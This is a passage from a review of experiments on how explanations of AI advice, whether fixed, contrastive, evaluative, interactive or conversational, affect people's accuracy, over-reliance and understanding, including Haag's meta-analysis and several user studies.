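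Final decisions made in under 2 seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on hard cases. Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the advice to 72.3% afterwards, about the same as the system's own accuracy.

The longer formats were also more persuasive. When the system disagreed with a participant's first answer, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9, relative to no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.0 to 21.7 and 1.2 to 20.7. Spillner and colleagues also report how often people switched when the system was right and when it was wrong:

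| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

When people without AI experience read a written description, they switched to wrong advice almost as readily as to right advice. This is close to what the persuasion theory predicts, since the text contained no more information than the highlights. People with AI experience were better at telling right advice from wrong when they read text, but not when they looked at bar charts.

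However, the groups differed in more than presentation. The groups with no explanation and with highlights took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI suggestions in advance and then created explanations to fit them. The text and bar-chart groups used a real model with explanations from SHAP. The system could therefore account for some of the difference between the groups. The analysis was also unplanned. Spillner and colleagues designed the study to test other hypotheses and began examining reading times when they saw how little attention participants paid to the explanations.

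### What the meta-analyses found

Single experiments like these can easily disagree by chance, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, he converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference in average accuracy between people given AI advice with explanations and a control group. $s$ is the standard deviation of individual participants' accuracy, and $J$ is a small correction for studies with few participants. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a value of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Haag then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

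| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Attributions against AI advice alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples against AI advice alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
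| Counterfactuals against AI advice alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Explained AI advice is clearly better than no support, but most of this gain comes from the advice itself. Adding an explanation improves performance by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point if the standard deviation is 10 points. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) covered only nine articles. Haag reports that it also found a small gain over AI advice alone, but that the gain was not statistically significant.

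Even the average gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering for instance whether researchers reported how they assigned people to groups and whether they later excluded many participants. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not significantly different from zero. When Haag removed only the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). A statistical test found no sign that researchers had held back unfavourable results, so weak study design seems more likely to have inflated the average.

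An effect this small also helps to explain why individual experiments contradict each other. An experiment comparing two groups needs about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.09. By the same calculation, Cau and Spano, with about 48 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 or more, and the diabetes experiments, with about 15 per group, only differences of about 1 or more. A statistically significant gain in accuracy from a study that small is therefore likely to be an overestimate, and a null result does little to rule out effects of the size Haag found.

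Some explanations may still help, even though the average effect is near zero. Results varied between studies more than chance would produce, and much of this variation came from five outliers. Without them, the average gain was 0.10 and most of the unexplained variation disappeared. Haag thinks these outliers probably reflect differences in context between studies.

### Why the formats may still differ

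The formats do not differ significantly (p = 0.49), but this is weak evidence that they work equally well, because the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are so uncertain. The gap between attributions and counterfactuals is 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.38 if the two estimates are treated as independent. Attributions could therefore be better than counterfactuals by four times the average benefit of explanations, or slightly worse. Only attributions show a significant gain, mainly because their estimate is more precise.

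The categories also combine explanations that work very differently. Haag counts anchors as counterfactuals, even though he calls them logical opposites. The examples category includes past cases both with and without the correct answer, a difference that seems to have mattered a great deal in the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Cau and Spano. If examples that reveal errors help and examples that conceal them do harm, the average effect could be close to zero even though the choice between them matters.

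Accuracy results are also hard to compare because they depend on how often the system is wrong, which experimenters often decide when they select cases. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 3 percentage points more of the right advice and 6 points more of the wrong advice in a yes-or-no task. With a system that is right 62.5% of the time, as in the cases that Chen and colleagues and Cau and Spano selected, accuracy falls by about 0.4 points. With a system that is right 83% of the time, as the loan model was on its test data, the same explanation raises accuracy by about 1.5 points. A format could therefore look harmful in one experiment and helpful in another even if people respond to it in the same way.

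The control groups differ as well. Some of those given AI advice alone saw only a prediction, while others also saw a confidence score. An explanation has less to add when people already have a score, particularly one that influences them as strongly as the score in the loan experiment did. Haag combined both kinds of group because there were too few studies to analyse them separately.

Haag's selection rules also admit only tasks in which each decision is either correct or incorrect, so the results don't apply to estimates such as a house price or the length of a hospital stay. He excluded experiments in which participants saw explanations only after deciding, even though such explanations could help people learn from the system and decide better next time. He also excluded designs in which the same people tried several kinds of support, since practice with one can affect performance with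 the next. Chen and colleagues used a design of this kind, and it produced the strongest result for examples.

Some of the studies that Haag discusses suggest that which format works depends on the task. In Herm's 2023 study of medical image classification, explanations of why the system chose one answer over another took less mental effort and led to better performance than explanations of how the model works or how to change its answer. Yet in Bauer and colleagues' (2023) investment task, "why" explanations changed the weight people gave to different pieces of information, sometimes for the worse. Counterfactual explanations might do better when people have to explore or learn, but Haag had too little data to test combinations of task and format.

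The meta-analysis also doesn't measure time or mental effort. In the dropout study, a written description took about twice as long as highlights that conveyed the same information. If two such formats led to the same accuracy, Haag's method would rate them as equal, but a loan officer with forty applications to review would have good reason to prefer the quicker one.

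## Experiments with explanations that address the user's own answer

Fixed explanations usually justify the AI system's answer the same way whatever the user was thinking. Two newer designs take the user's answer into account. If a doctor suspects heart failure and the system's answer is pneumonia, a system with the first design recommends pneumonia and explains why it fits the X-ray better than heart failure. With the second design, the system recommends nothing, and the doctor can look up the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Both designs draw on the theory that people ask why one thing is true rather than another.

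### Predicting what the user would choose

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested the first design. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the best of seven exercises for that person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor and group activities. The system recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and group classes. In the contrastive explanation, participants first read that many people would choose resistance training, and then that resistance training builds muscle better but pilates does more for flexibility.

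To predict the foil (here, resistance training), the researchers first asked 20 people to choose exercises for five characters each, without AI. Each choice implied that the chosen exercise was better than the six others, so 100 choices gave 600 comparisons. From these, a simple classifier learned how much weight people give to intensity, goals and preferences. It correctly predicted 69% of comparisons not used to train it, where guessing would get 50%. A second classifier learned an expert's weights from 322 comparisons by a specialist in human movement. The foil was the exercise, other than the system's recommendation, that scored highest on the weights learned from the 20 people.

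The software then compared the two exercises using the expert's weights:

$$\Delta = w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

Here $g$ measures how well an exercise $y$ suits the person $x$ on each criterion, $w_e$ holds the expert's weights, and $\circ$ multiplies them element by element. Suppose pilates scores 1 for muscle, 3 for flexibility and 2 for preferences, while resistance training scores 2, 0 and 2. The differences are −1, +3 and 0. The explanation therefore acknowledges that resistance training is better for muscle, gives flexibility as the reason to choose pilates, and leaves out preferences. GPT-4 turned the result into sentences and added linking facts, such as that cardio exercise helps with weight loss.

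### Better skills but no better reliance

The experiment had 628 participants after exclusions. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 10 of the 14 questions. One group had no AI and another had ordinary explanations. Three groups had contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's answer with a predicted foil, a random foil, or the participant's own answer. Participants in the last of these groups gave their answer before seeing the AI's advice.

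| Group | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

The scores in the middle column are adjusted for how well participants did at the start. Predicted foils led to significantly better scores than ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), although the difference of 8 percentage points is less than half a question out of five. The difference between ordinary explanations and no AI was not significant. Comparisons with the no-AI group may favor the AI groups, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the AI groups but not from the no-AI group.

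While the AI was present, accuracy did not differ significantly between explanations with predicted foils (56%) and ordinary explanations (58%). Both groups would have scored 71% by accepting every recommendation. Over-reliance was also the same, so participants learned about exercise but did not get better at judging when to follow the system. When the advice was wrong, people with AI were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it on the same questions.

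Whenever the system was wrong, it recommended a mistake that lay people often make, and the foil was a worse mistake, so participants were comparing two wrong answers. This made wrong advice especially hard to reject. A foil that was sometimes right might have reduced over-reliance, but this experiment could not test that.

The skill gain may matter more in jobs where people sometimes decide without the system. But the test came immediately after the practice, so it doesn't show whether the learning lasts. Buçinca and colleagues also note that participants could learn and reuse facts from their task, whereas a task such as hiring offers fewer such facts. Even after the practice, participants working alone were much less accurate than the system.

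### When the predicted answer is wrong

A predicted foil may not be what the user had in mind. The researchers couldn't check this directly, because participants in that group never gave an answer before they saw the recommendation. Random foils, which offer an indirect test, led to less learning than predicted foils (41% compared with 47%), but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Most random foils still suited the fictional person in some way, so they were milder mistakes than, for example, comparing pneumonia with a broken rib.

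Naming a foil can also lead people to choose it. Participants who rejected the system's recommendation were more likely to choose the foil if the explanation had named it, and they chose random foils about as often as predicted ones. A user who had never considered resistance training may start to consider it because the explanation mentions it.

The group whose own answers served as foils learned no more than the group with predicted foils, and not significantly more than the group with ordinary explanations. This suggests that the benefit didn't come only from addressing what users really thought. One possible reason for the result is that people in the own-answer group received an ordinary explanation whenever they already agreed with the system. They also felt less competent and less free to choose than the group with predicted foils. Committing to an answer first usually makes people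 less likely to follow wrong advice, but it didn't here. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a direct argument against a person's answer may be more persuasive, which would cancel the benefit of committing first.

The prediction was fairly crude. In a check on 50 new characters, the lay and expert models ranked the same exercise first for 60% of them. In those cases the software used the lay model's second-ranked exercise as the foil, but still presented it as what many people would choose. About 63% of the foils were also the expert model's second-ranked exercise. A designer could therefore produce a similar explanation in most cases without any data on users, though the experiment didn't test whether people would learn as much from it.

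### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that contrastive explanations of this kind only give reasons for the recommended option and against the others, when the user may also need to know the weaknesses of the recommendation and the strengths of an alternative. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user suggests an answer and the system responds with evidence for and against it. The system may narrow down the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one.

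His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows the evidence in favour (the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then look at the same kind of evidence for melanoma.

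Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists that he cites, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The most successful formed an early hypothesis and looked for evidence against it. This supports giving people evidence against their preferred option more strongly than it supports a screen that shows every option at once.

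Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. That would exclude a loan officer with forty applications to review. He also acknowledges that users who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

### A test with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of the idea that measures each piece of evidence by its weight:

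$$W = \log P(x_i \mid h) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{not } h)$$

The weight compares how common a feature $x_i$ is when hypothesis $h$ is true with how common it is when $h$ is false. Suppose 60% of borrowers who defaulted had a debt ratio above 40%, compared with 30% of those who repaid. A ratio above 40% then has a weight of log 2, or 0.69, in favour of default. If 20% of defaulters and 40% of repayers had been in their jobs for more than five years, that job history has a weight of −0.69, which cancels out the weight of the debt ratio.

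In the experiment, 302 online participants used six features to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a recommendation with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price band it referred to. A third saw the evidence for all three bands and no recommendation.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence for all options |
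|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The error score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the likelihood people gave their answer and whether it was right (1) or wrong (0). People shown evidence for all options scored significantly better than those given either alternative, and took no longer. However, someone who gave every answer a likelihood of 50% would score 0.25, so even the best group was poorly calibrated.

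Over-reliance fell by about 20 points in both groups that saw no recommendation. Withholding the recommendation therefore seems to account for most of the fall, while showing evidence for every option led people to reject fewer right answers. Participants in these two groups never saw the AI's prediction, so the researchers could only measure how often their answers agreed with it.

Participants could partly reconstruct that prediction because the researchers had made all options equally common in their data, and in that case the system would recommend the option with the largest total weight. Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence for all options used it more than the other groups did, and noticed when two bands had similar support. But for one expensive house, the evidence misleadingly favoured a medium price and counted strongly against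 a high one, and everyone in that group chose medium even though they saw no recommendation.

### A test with incomes

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found that evaluative AI did not significantly improve decisions. Online participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. To raise the stakes, they could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates, twice their fixed payment. The five groups received no help, a recommendation, evidence for and against, both the recommendation and the evidence, or two buttons that revealed the evidence on request. The buttons represented evaluative AI because they let people decide what to look at. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

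The results could conflict because the house-price experiment showed the evidence from the start, while the evaluative group in the income experiment had to ask for it. Four estimates per person also give a noisy measure of skill, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Both experiments used lay people, whereas Miller's argument concerns accountable experts who can suggest their own hypotheses. The software in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), which shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, is closer to that setting, but Kornowicz reports that nobody had yet tested it with users.

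Kornowicz's task also had only two answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other. In such tasks, a list of pros and cons is a feature attribution sorted by sign, and it can mislead readers who don't know the starting score. For example, the approved loan applicant has an income of 45, a debt ratio of 24% and 2 years in the job. Compared with the average applicant, his debt adds 0.48 to his score, while his income and time in the job together subtract 0.85. The list appears to favour refusal, but the model approves him because the average applicant's score, where the calculation starts, is +1.0.

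### The cost of arguing both sides

Evidence on both sides may make people doubt good advice as well as bad. In the house-price experiment, under-reliance was 6.6 percentage points higher with evidence for all options than with a recommendation, while over-reliance was 20.6 points lower. This trade-off looked favourable partly because the researchers had chosen houses for which the system was wrong half the time.

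With a more accurate system, the balance changes. Assume that participants would react in the same way, and that everyone who departed from a wrong prediction chose the right price band, which is the best case for evaluative AI. If the system is right in a share $a$ of cases, the net gain in correct decisions, in percentage points, is

$$20.6(1 - a) - 6.6a$$

When the system is right half the time, people make correct decisions 7 percentage points more often with evaluative AI than with an ordinary recommendation, but this gain falls to zero at a system accuracy of about 76%. When the system is right 83% of the time, they would do about 2 points better with an ordinary recommendation. They might still prefer evaluative AI if following a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

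Miller could reply that giving both sides doesn't mean giving them equal weight, since a well-supported answer should have much stronger evidence in its favour. That reply holds only if people notice how strong the evidence is and don't just count the points on each side. Arguing both sides has helped in another task, fact-checking, where Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which language-model arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance on wrong answers.

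### Mixed results for shorter and more selective answers

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones for software agents that choose actions according to their beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, a full explanation of why an agent fetched its own staff card contains six reasons, but only two are needed to explain why it didn't borrow a colleague's. Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, full explanations grew longer as decisions became more complex, but the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten reasons.

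In a survey, 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios, preferred full ones in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones, but not significantly more than those who received none. Participants made no decisions with the systems' help, so these ratings don't show whether they could have spotted an error.

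One of the scenarios shows how an unexpected foil can spoil an explanation. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer explained why it hadn't tossed the pancake in the air. The answer didn't mention that the pancake was ready, because it had to be ready for either method. Winikoff suggests that people who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment may therefore have preferred the full explanation.

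Selective explanations, which include only the most relevant reasons, can also omit what the user wanted to know. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked lay people to rate six explanation styles in written scenarios about loans, medical diagnoses and other automated decisions. The styles included a complete list of causes and comparisons with another person, with the user's own past, or with a hypothetical change. Contrastive explanations were not the easiest to understand or the most popular overall, and ratings varied with the person and the situation. The participants imagined being affected by a decision, and an officer who has to make the decision may value different things.

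Earlier results on decisions are also mixed. Ahn and colleagues cite one study in which contrastive explanations helped people recognise emotions in speech, and another in which such explanations failed to calibrate trust. They also cite evidence that over-reliance falls when users help select what an explanation includes. This may work partly because users no longer depend on the software's prediction of what is relevant. However, it requires more effort from them.

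### When the alternative is easy to name

When there are only two possible answers, such as approval and refusal, or pneumonia and heart failure, the software can name the foil without knowing anything about the user. With seven possible diagnoses, the software has to predict the foil, which it can do using records of past decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the treatment in an official guideline as the foil where one exists, since a doctor is likely to have it in mind.

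A price has no natural list of alternatives. If the system values a house at £300,000, the user may have expected £290,000 or £200,000, and each may need a different explanation. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing prices into three bands. But if the boundary between two bands were £250,000, valuations of £249,000 and £251,000 would count as different answers, while £260,000 and £400,000 could count as the same one. Asking for the user's own estimate gives an exact foil but adds a step.

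An open-ended plan is harder still, because two treatment plans can differ in their drugs, doses, timing and order. Winikoff's software can find alternatives because a programmer has already written out the agent's options at each step, but a doctor's treatment plan has no such list. When the user doesn't name a foil, the software collects the reasons that apply to any possible foil, which makes the explanation longer again. Even a doctor who describes her own plan may differ from the system on a dozen points, only one or two of which matter to the patient.

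## Experiments comparing interactive with fixed explanations

An interactive tool usually shows people more information than a fixed explanation does. If they make better decisions with the tool, the reason may be the extra information rather than their control over the tool. For example, the loan officer who tried out changes to an applicant's record might have learned as much in less time from a printed table of the same results. To separate the two causes, experimenters have to let one group control the tool and only show equivalent results to another group, but few have done so.

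The clearest gain from interaction comes from a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues, as described by Kölmel and colleagues. In a scenario about student applications, some people could use sliders to change the weights of the factors in an explanation. They understood the algorithm better than people with a fixed version, both by their own account and on objective questions, but they took longer. Kölmel and colleagues point out that in many comparisons like this one, the interactive group can learn more about the model, which may explain part of the gain.

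Two studies by Bove and colleagues fit that explanation. In a 2022 study of an insurance scenario, the interactive part was little more than a sorted display of the relevant features. Participants preferred it but didn't understand the model any better. In a 2023 study of a loan scenario, understanding improved, but participants also received more content, since they saw several counterfactuals instead of one.

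### Changing the inputs before deciding

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether people make better decisions when they can change the model's inputs. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. Each task had 1,296 online participants in six groups. After a few practice examples, everyone judged 20 cases. Ten resembled the model's training data, and ten came from a range absent from that data, such as defendants under 25 when the model was trained on older defendants. Liu and colleagues expected people to catch more of the model's mistakes in the unfamiliar cases.

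People with the fixed explanation saw the prediction and the features that counted for and against it. People with the interactive explanation could also edit the defendant's record, or delete words from the biography, and see the new prediction. They also saw a table of feature weights, so they had more information as well as more control.

Even so, they were no more accurate than people with fixed explanations in any of the three tasks, whether the cases were familiar or not. This null result is stronger evidence than most because, with 216 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. It would probably miss a gain as small as the 0.09 that Haag found for explanations in general.

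People had the most reason to be careful with the unfamiliar pretrial cases, because the model's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55.0% on them. In these cases, people who had fixed explanations throughout followed right predictions significantly more often than wrong ones. People who had interactive explanations throughout showed no significant difference, and they agreed with the model most often overall. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the gap between following right and wrong predictions differed between the two groups, so the result is only weak evidence that interaction made people less discerning.

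Participants nevertheless rated the interactive help as more useful in both tasks about defendants. The interactive groups also spent more time, with a median of 12 minutes compared with 7 for the non-interactive groups. Part of that gap may be because the non-interactive groups included people who had no AI help and fewer practice examples.

Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 people use the tools while thinking aloud. Some ignored the controls unless prompted, and others played with them for a long time. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used the controls on the first few examples to find where the prediction flipped, then stopped because there was no more to learn. A loan officer could use such a tool in the same way, exploring the model during training and relying on a short display afterwards. In the pretrial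 task, people who had interactive explanations only during practice performed best relative to the model on unfamiliar cases, but the difference was not significant.

Liu and colleagues also warn that interaction may magnify people's biases. When participants named the three features that had influenced them most, those who had used the interactive tools chose age more often in the pretrial task, and race and sex more often in the reoffending task. This analysis was exploratory and relied on self-reports. Race was among the three features most closely correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so participants could have named it because of what they had learned from the data.

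### Editing an image explanation

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let users choose which parts of a photograph a bird classifier used. The classifier divides the photograph into 49 patches and compares them with patches from similar training images. In the fixed version, users saw its prediction beside five training images, with the matching patches marked. In the editable version, they could also select patches, such as those showing the beak, and get a new prediction and explanation. Users then accepted or rejected the original prediction, which was right about half the time.

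The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. They were correct 73.57% of the time with the editable version and 72.68% with the fixed one (p = 0.749). They also caught errors at nearly the same rate, rejecting 59.4% of wrong predictions with the editable version and 60.1% with the fixed one.

On average, users of the editable version requested about two new predictions per photograph. How often they accepted the original one depended on whether the prediction had changed:

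| Result of the edits | Accepted, when the original was right | Accepted, when the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | 91% | 47% |
| Changed to a wrong species | 75% | 38% |
| Changed to the right species | – | 35% |

Users took a prediction that stayed the same as a sign that the classifier was right. When the prediction changed, acceptance fell by 16 points for right predictions and by only 9 to 12 points for wrong ones. Changes therefore made users more doubtful without making them much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Checking whether a prediction changes helps only if wrong predictions change much more often than right ones, and a classifier can repeat the same mistake however the user directs it.

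Nguyen and colleagues suggest that directing the classifier's attention added little because the birds were already clearly visible. Editing might help more with cluttered images. The classifier also chooses from the 50 most similar training images, so no edit can produce the right answer if none of them shows the right species. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the reported averages and spreads are consistent with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6.

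### Separating control from information

Kölmel and colleagues designed their experiment to give every group equivalent information. Their 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, had 30 minutes to work out how a classifier reached its yes-or-no answers. The data had five meaningless features, labelled A to E, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A, B and C affected the answer, while D and E were related only to each other.

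Participants chose among ten cases and could click a button as often as they liked to get ten counterfactuals for the current case. For the first group, the settings that produced the counterfactuals never changed. For the second group, the software picked new weights at random on every click and sometimes excluded a feature. The third group set the weights and exclusions with sliders. Afterwards, all participants named the features that affected the answer, predicted the answers for new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse an answer.

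| Average | Fixed settings | Settings varied by software | Settings chosen by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases selected plus sets requested) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

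People with sliders explored about twice as much as people with fixed settings, but they understood the classifier no better and were no more satisfied with the explanations. They also found the task more demanding and more frustrating.

The groups did not have quite the same information, however. People with fixed settings could request more counterfactuals, but always under the same settings, and they typically made only one request per case. The other two groups could see, for instance, what would reverse the answer if feature A had to stay the same. Comparing those two groups is the cleaner test of control, because both saw varied counterfactuals but only one chose the settings. Their understanding did not differ significantly, but the group with control was significantly more frustrated. Mental demand was significantly higher in both groups than with fixed settings, so varied explanations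 seem to take more thought even when the software varies them.

People with sliders excluded features about a third of the time, more than twice as often as the software did. Kölmel and colleagues think these users were trying to simplify the task. They also suggest that people with fixed settings rated their understanding highest because people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, especially when they see less of them. But the group with fixed settings scored no lower on the objective questions, so it's also possible that the slider users underestimated what they had learned.

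With about 21 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences in understanding, of around 1.3 points out of 10 or more, and scores were already high. It had no task in which participants could accept or reject advice, so the results concern learning about a model and provide no direct evidence about over-reliance. Participants also had no outside knowledge to bring to the tool, such as an applicant's new job, so they had to invent their own questions. Kölmel and colleagues recommend telling users what each control is good for, such as which hypothesis a change would test.

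### Conversation compared with a dashboard

Conversation might remove some of the frustration, because users don't have to operate sliders. He et al. compared conversational tools with a dashboard in a loan task with 306 online participants. Each participant judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right on seven of them. One group saw only the advice. The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation from a menu, and three other groups got the same five kinds through a conversation. The first conversational group picked questions from buttons. The second did too, but the tool also steered users towards the three features they had named as most important when deciding alone, an idea borrowed from Miller's evaluative AI. The third used the GPT-4 assistant described earlier.

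| | Advice only | Dashboard | Buttons | Steered buttons | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

All four tools made people more likely to agree with the AI system and less likely to keep a correct answer when the system was wrong. Relative self-reliance was significantly lower with GPT-4 than with the dashboard. Only the button conversation significantly increased how often people switched to correct advice, compared with advice alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

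He and colleagues found no significant advantage for conversation over a dashboard in either understanding or trust, although their abstract states that conversation can improve both. People who used GPT-4 did worse on the one objective measure of understanding, which compared the features they considered most important with those that most influenced the model's output.

The GPT-4 group spent 40 minutes longer than the advice-only group, or about four minutes per application, although they may have spent some of this waiting for replies or learning to use the tool. A bank would gain very little from the extra time. The experiment doesn't show whether a short fixed explanation would have done better, because the dashboard was also interactive and no group had a fixed display.

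### Learning whom to trust over repeated conversations

Participants in the study by He and colleagues were using the system for the first time. An officer who talks to the same assistant for months might learn when to doubt it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this over five conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of these questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four, the model argued always for the right answer, always for the wrong one or, in some experiments, for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

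In the third experiment, 420 students either had these conversations or read a one-line hint naming the answer, without any reasons. Half learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was always one they had answered correctly with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of participants who gave up their correct answer:

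| | Conversation, adviser previously right | Conversation, adviser previously wrong | Hint, adviser previously right | Hint, adviser previously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each question | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

Participants learned to resist an AI adviser that had been wrong when they received feedback, but the adviser's record made no significant difference when they didn't. In an earlier experiment, which ended with a question participants were unsure about, about 90% of answers given without feedback changed after the adviser's advice, whether it had been right or wrong before. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these advisers starts high and falls when people see evidence of mistakes, rather than building up with good advice.

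Conversation was far more persuasive than a hint, but it also supplied arguments that the hint lacked, so the arguments alone could explain the difference. Many experiments on interactive explanations have the same problem. Comparing conversation with a written paragraph that makes the same arguments would be fairer.

Conversation may also have helped people to recognise good arguments. In the first four conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with them, participants adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. With hints, they adopted it 25% of the time if it was true and 32% if it was false. But this analysis was exploratory, and each adviser was always right or always wrong on these questions, so the effect of a true argument is hard to separate from the effect of the adviser's record.

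This model had instructions to persuade people of false answers, which a loan assistant normally would not have, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Feedback probably matters there too, but loan officers get it very late. A bank could give them faster feedback by adding old applications with known outcomes to their practice cases.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Interaction can also make people think before they rely on the system, for example by hiding its advice until they have given their own answer. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by He and colleagues, these steps reduced over-reliance. This fits the theory that people weigh effort against benefit. Someone who has already worked through a case has less to gain from accepting the advice without checking it, and can see at once whether it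 differs from their own answer.

Deciding before seeing the system's advice does not protect people enough from a persuasive explanation. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, all participants first decided alone and named the features that mattered most to them. Those shown explanations still abandoned most of their correct answers when the system was wrong. Over-reliance might have been even worse if they had not decided first, but the experiment could not test this because no group saw the advice from the start. Steering people back to the features they had named brought no significant improvement over the ordinary buttons.

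People may also dislike having to answer first. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the group that had to do so gave lower ratings of their own competence and freedom, though explanations that argued against their answers may have contributed. The what-if tools that Liu and colleagues tested led to higher ratings but no gain in accuracy. A bank that chose its tools by staff ratings could therefore drop a useful safeguard and keep a tool that staff like but that doesn't improve their accuracy.

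Deciding first has a practical advantage for interactive tools, because the officer can explore only the cases where she and the system disagree. The averages He and colleagues report suggest that participants initially disagreed with the system on roughly a third of applications. If exploring a case takes 5 minutes, an officer with forty applications would spend about 65 minutes on the disagreements, compared with 200 minutes on all forty. But she would have to judge all forty alone first, and she would never explore the cases where she and the system made the same mistake.

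## Experiments comparing retrieved evidence with written explanations

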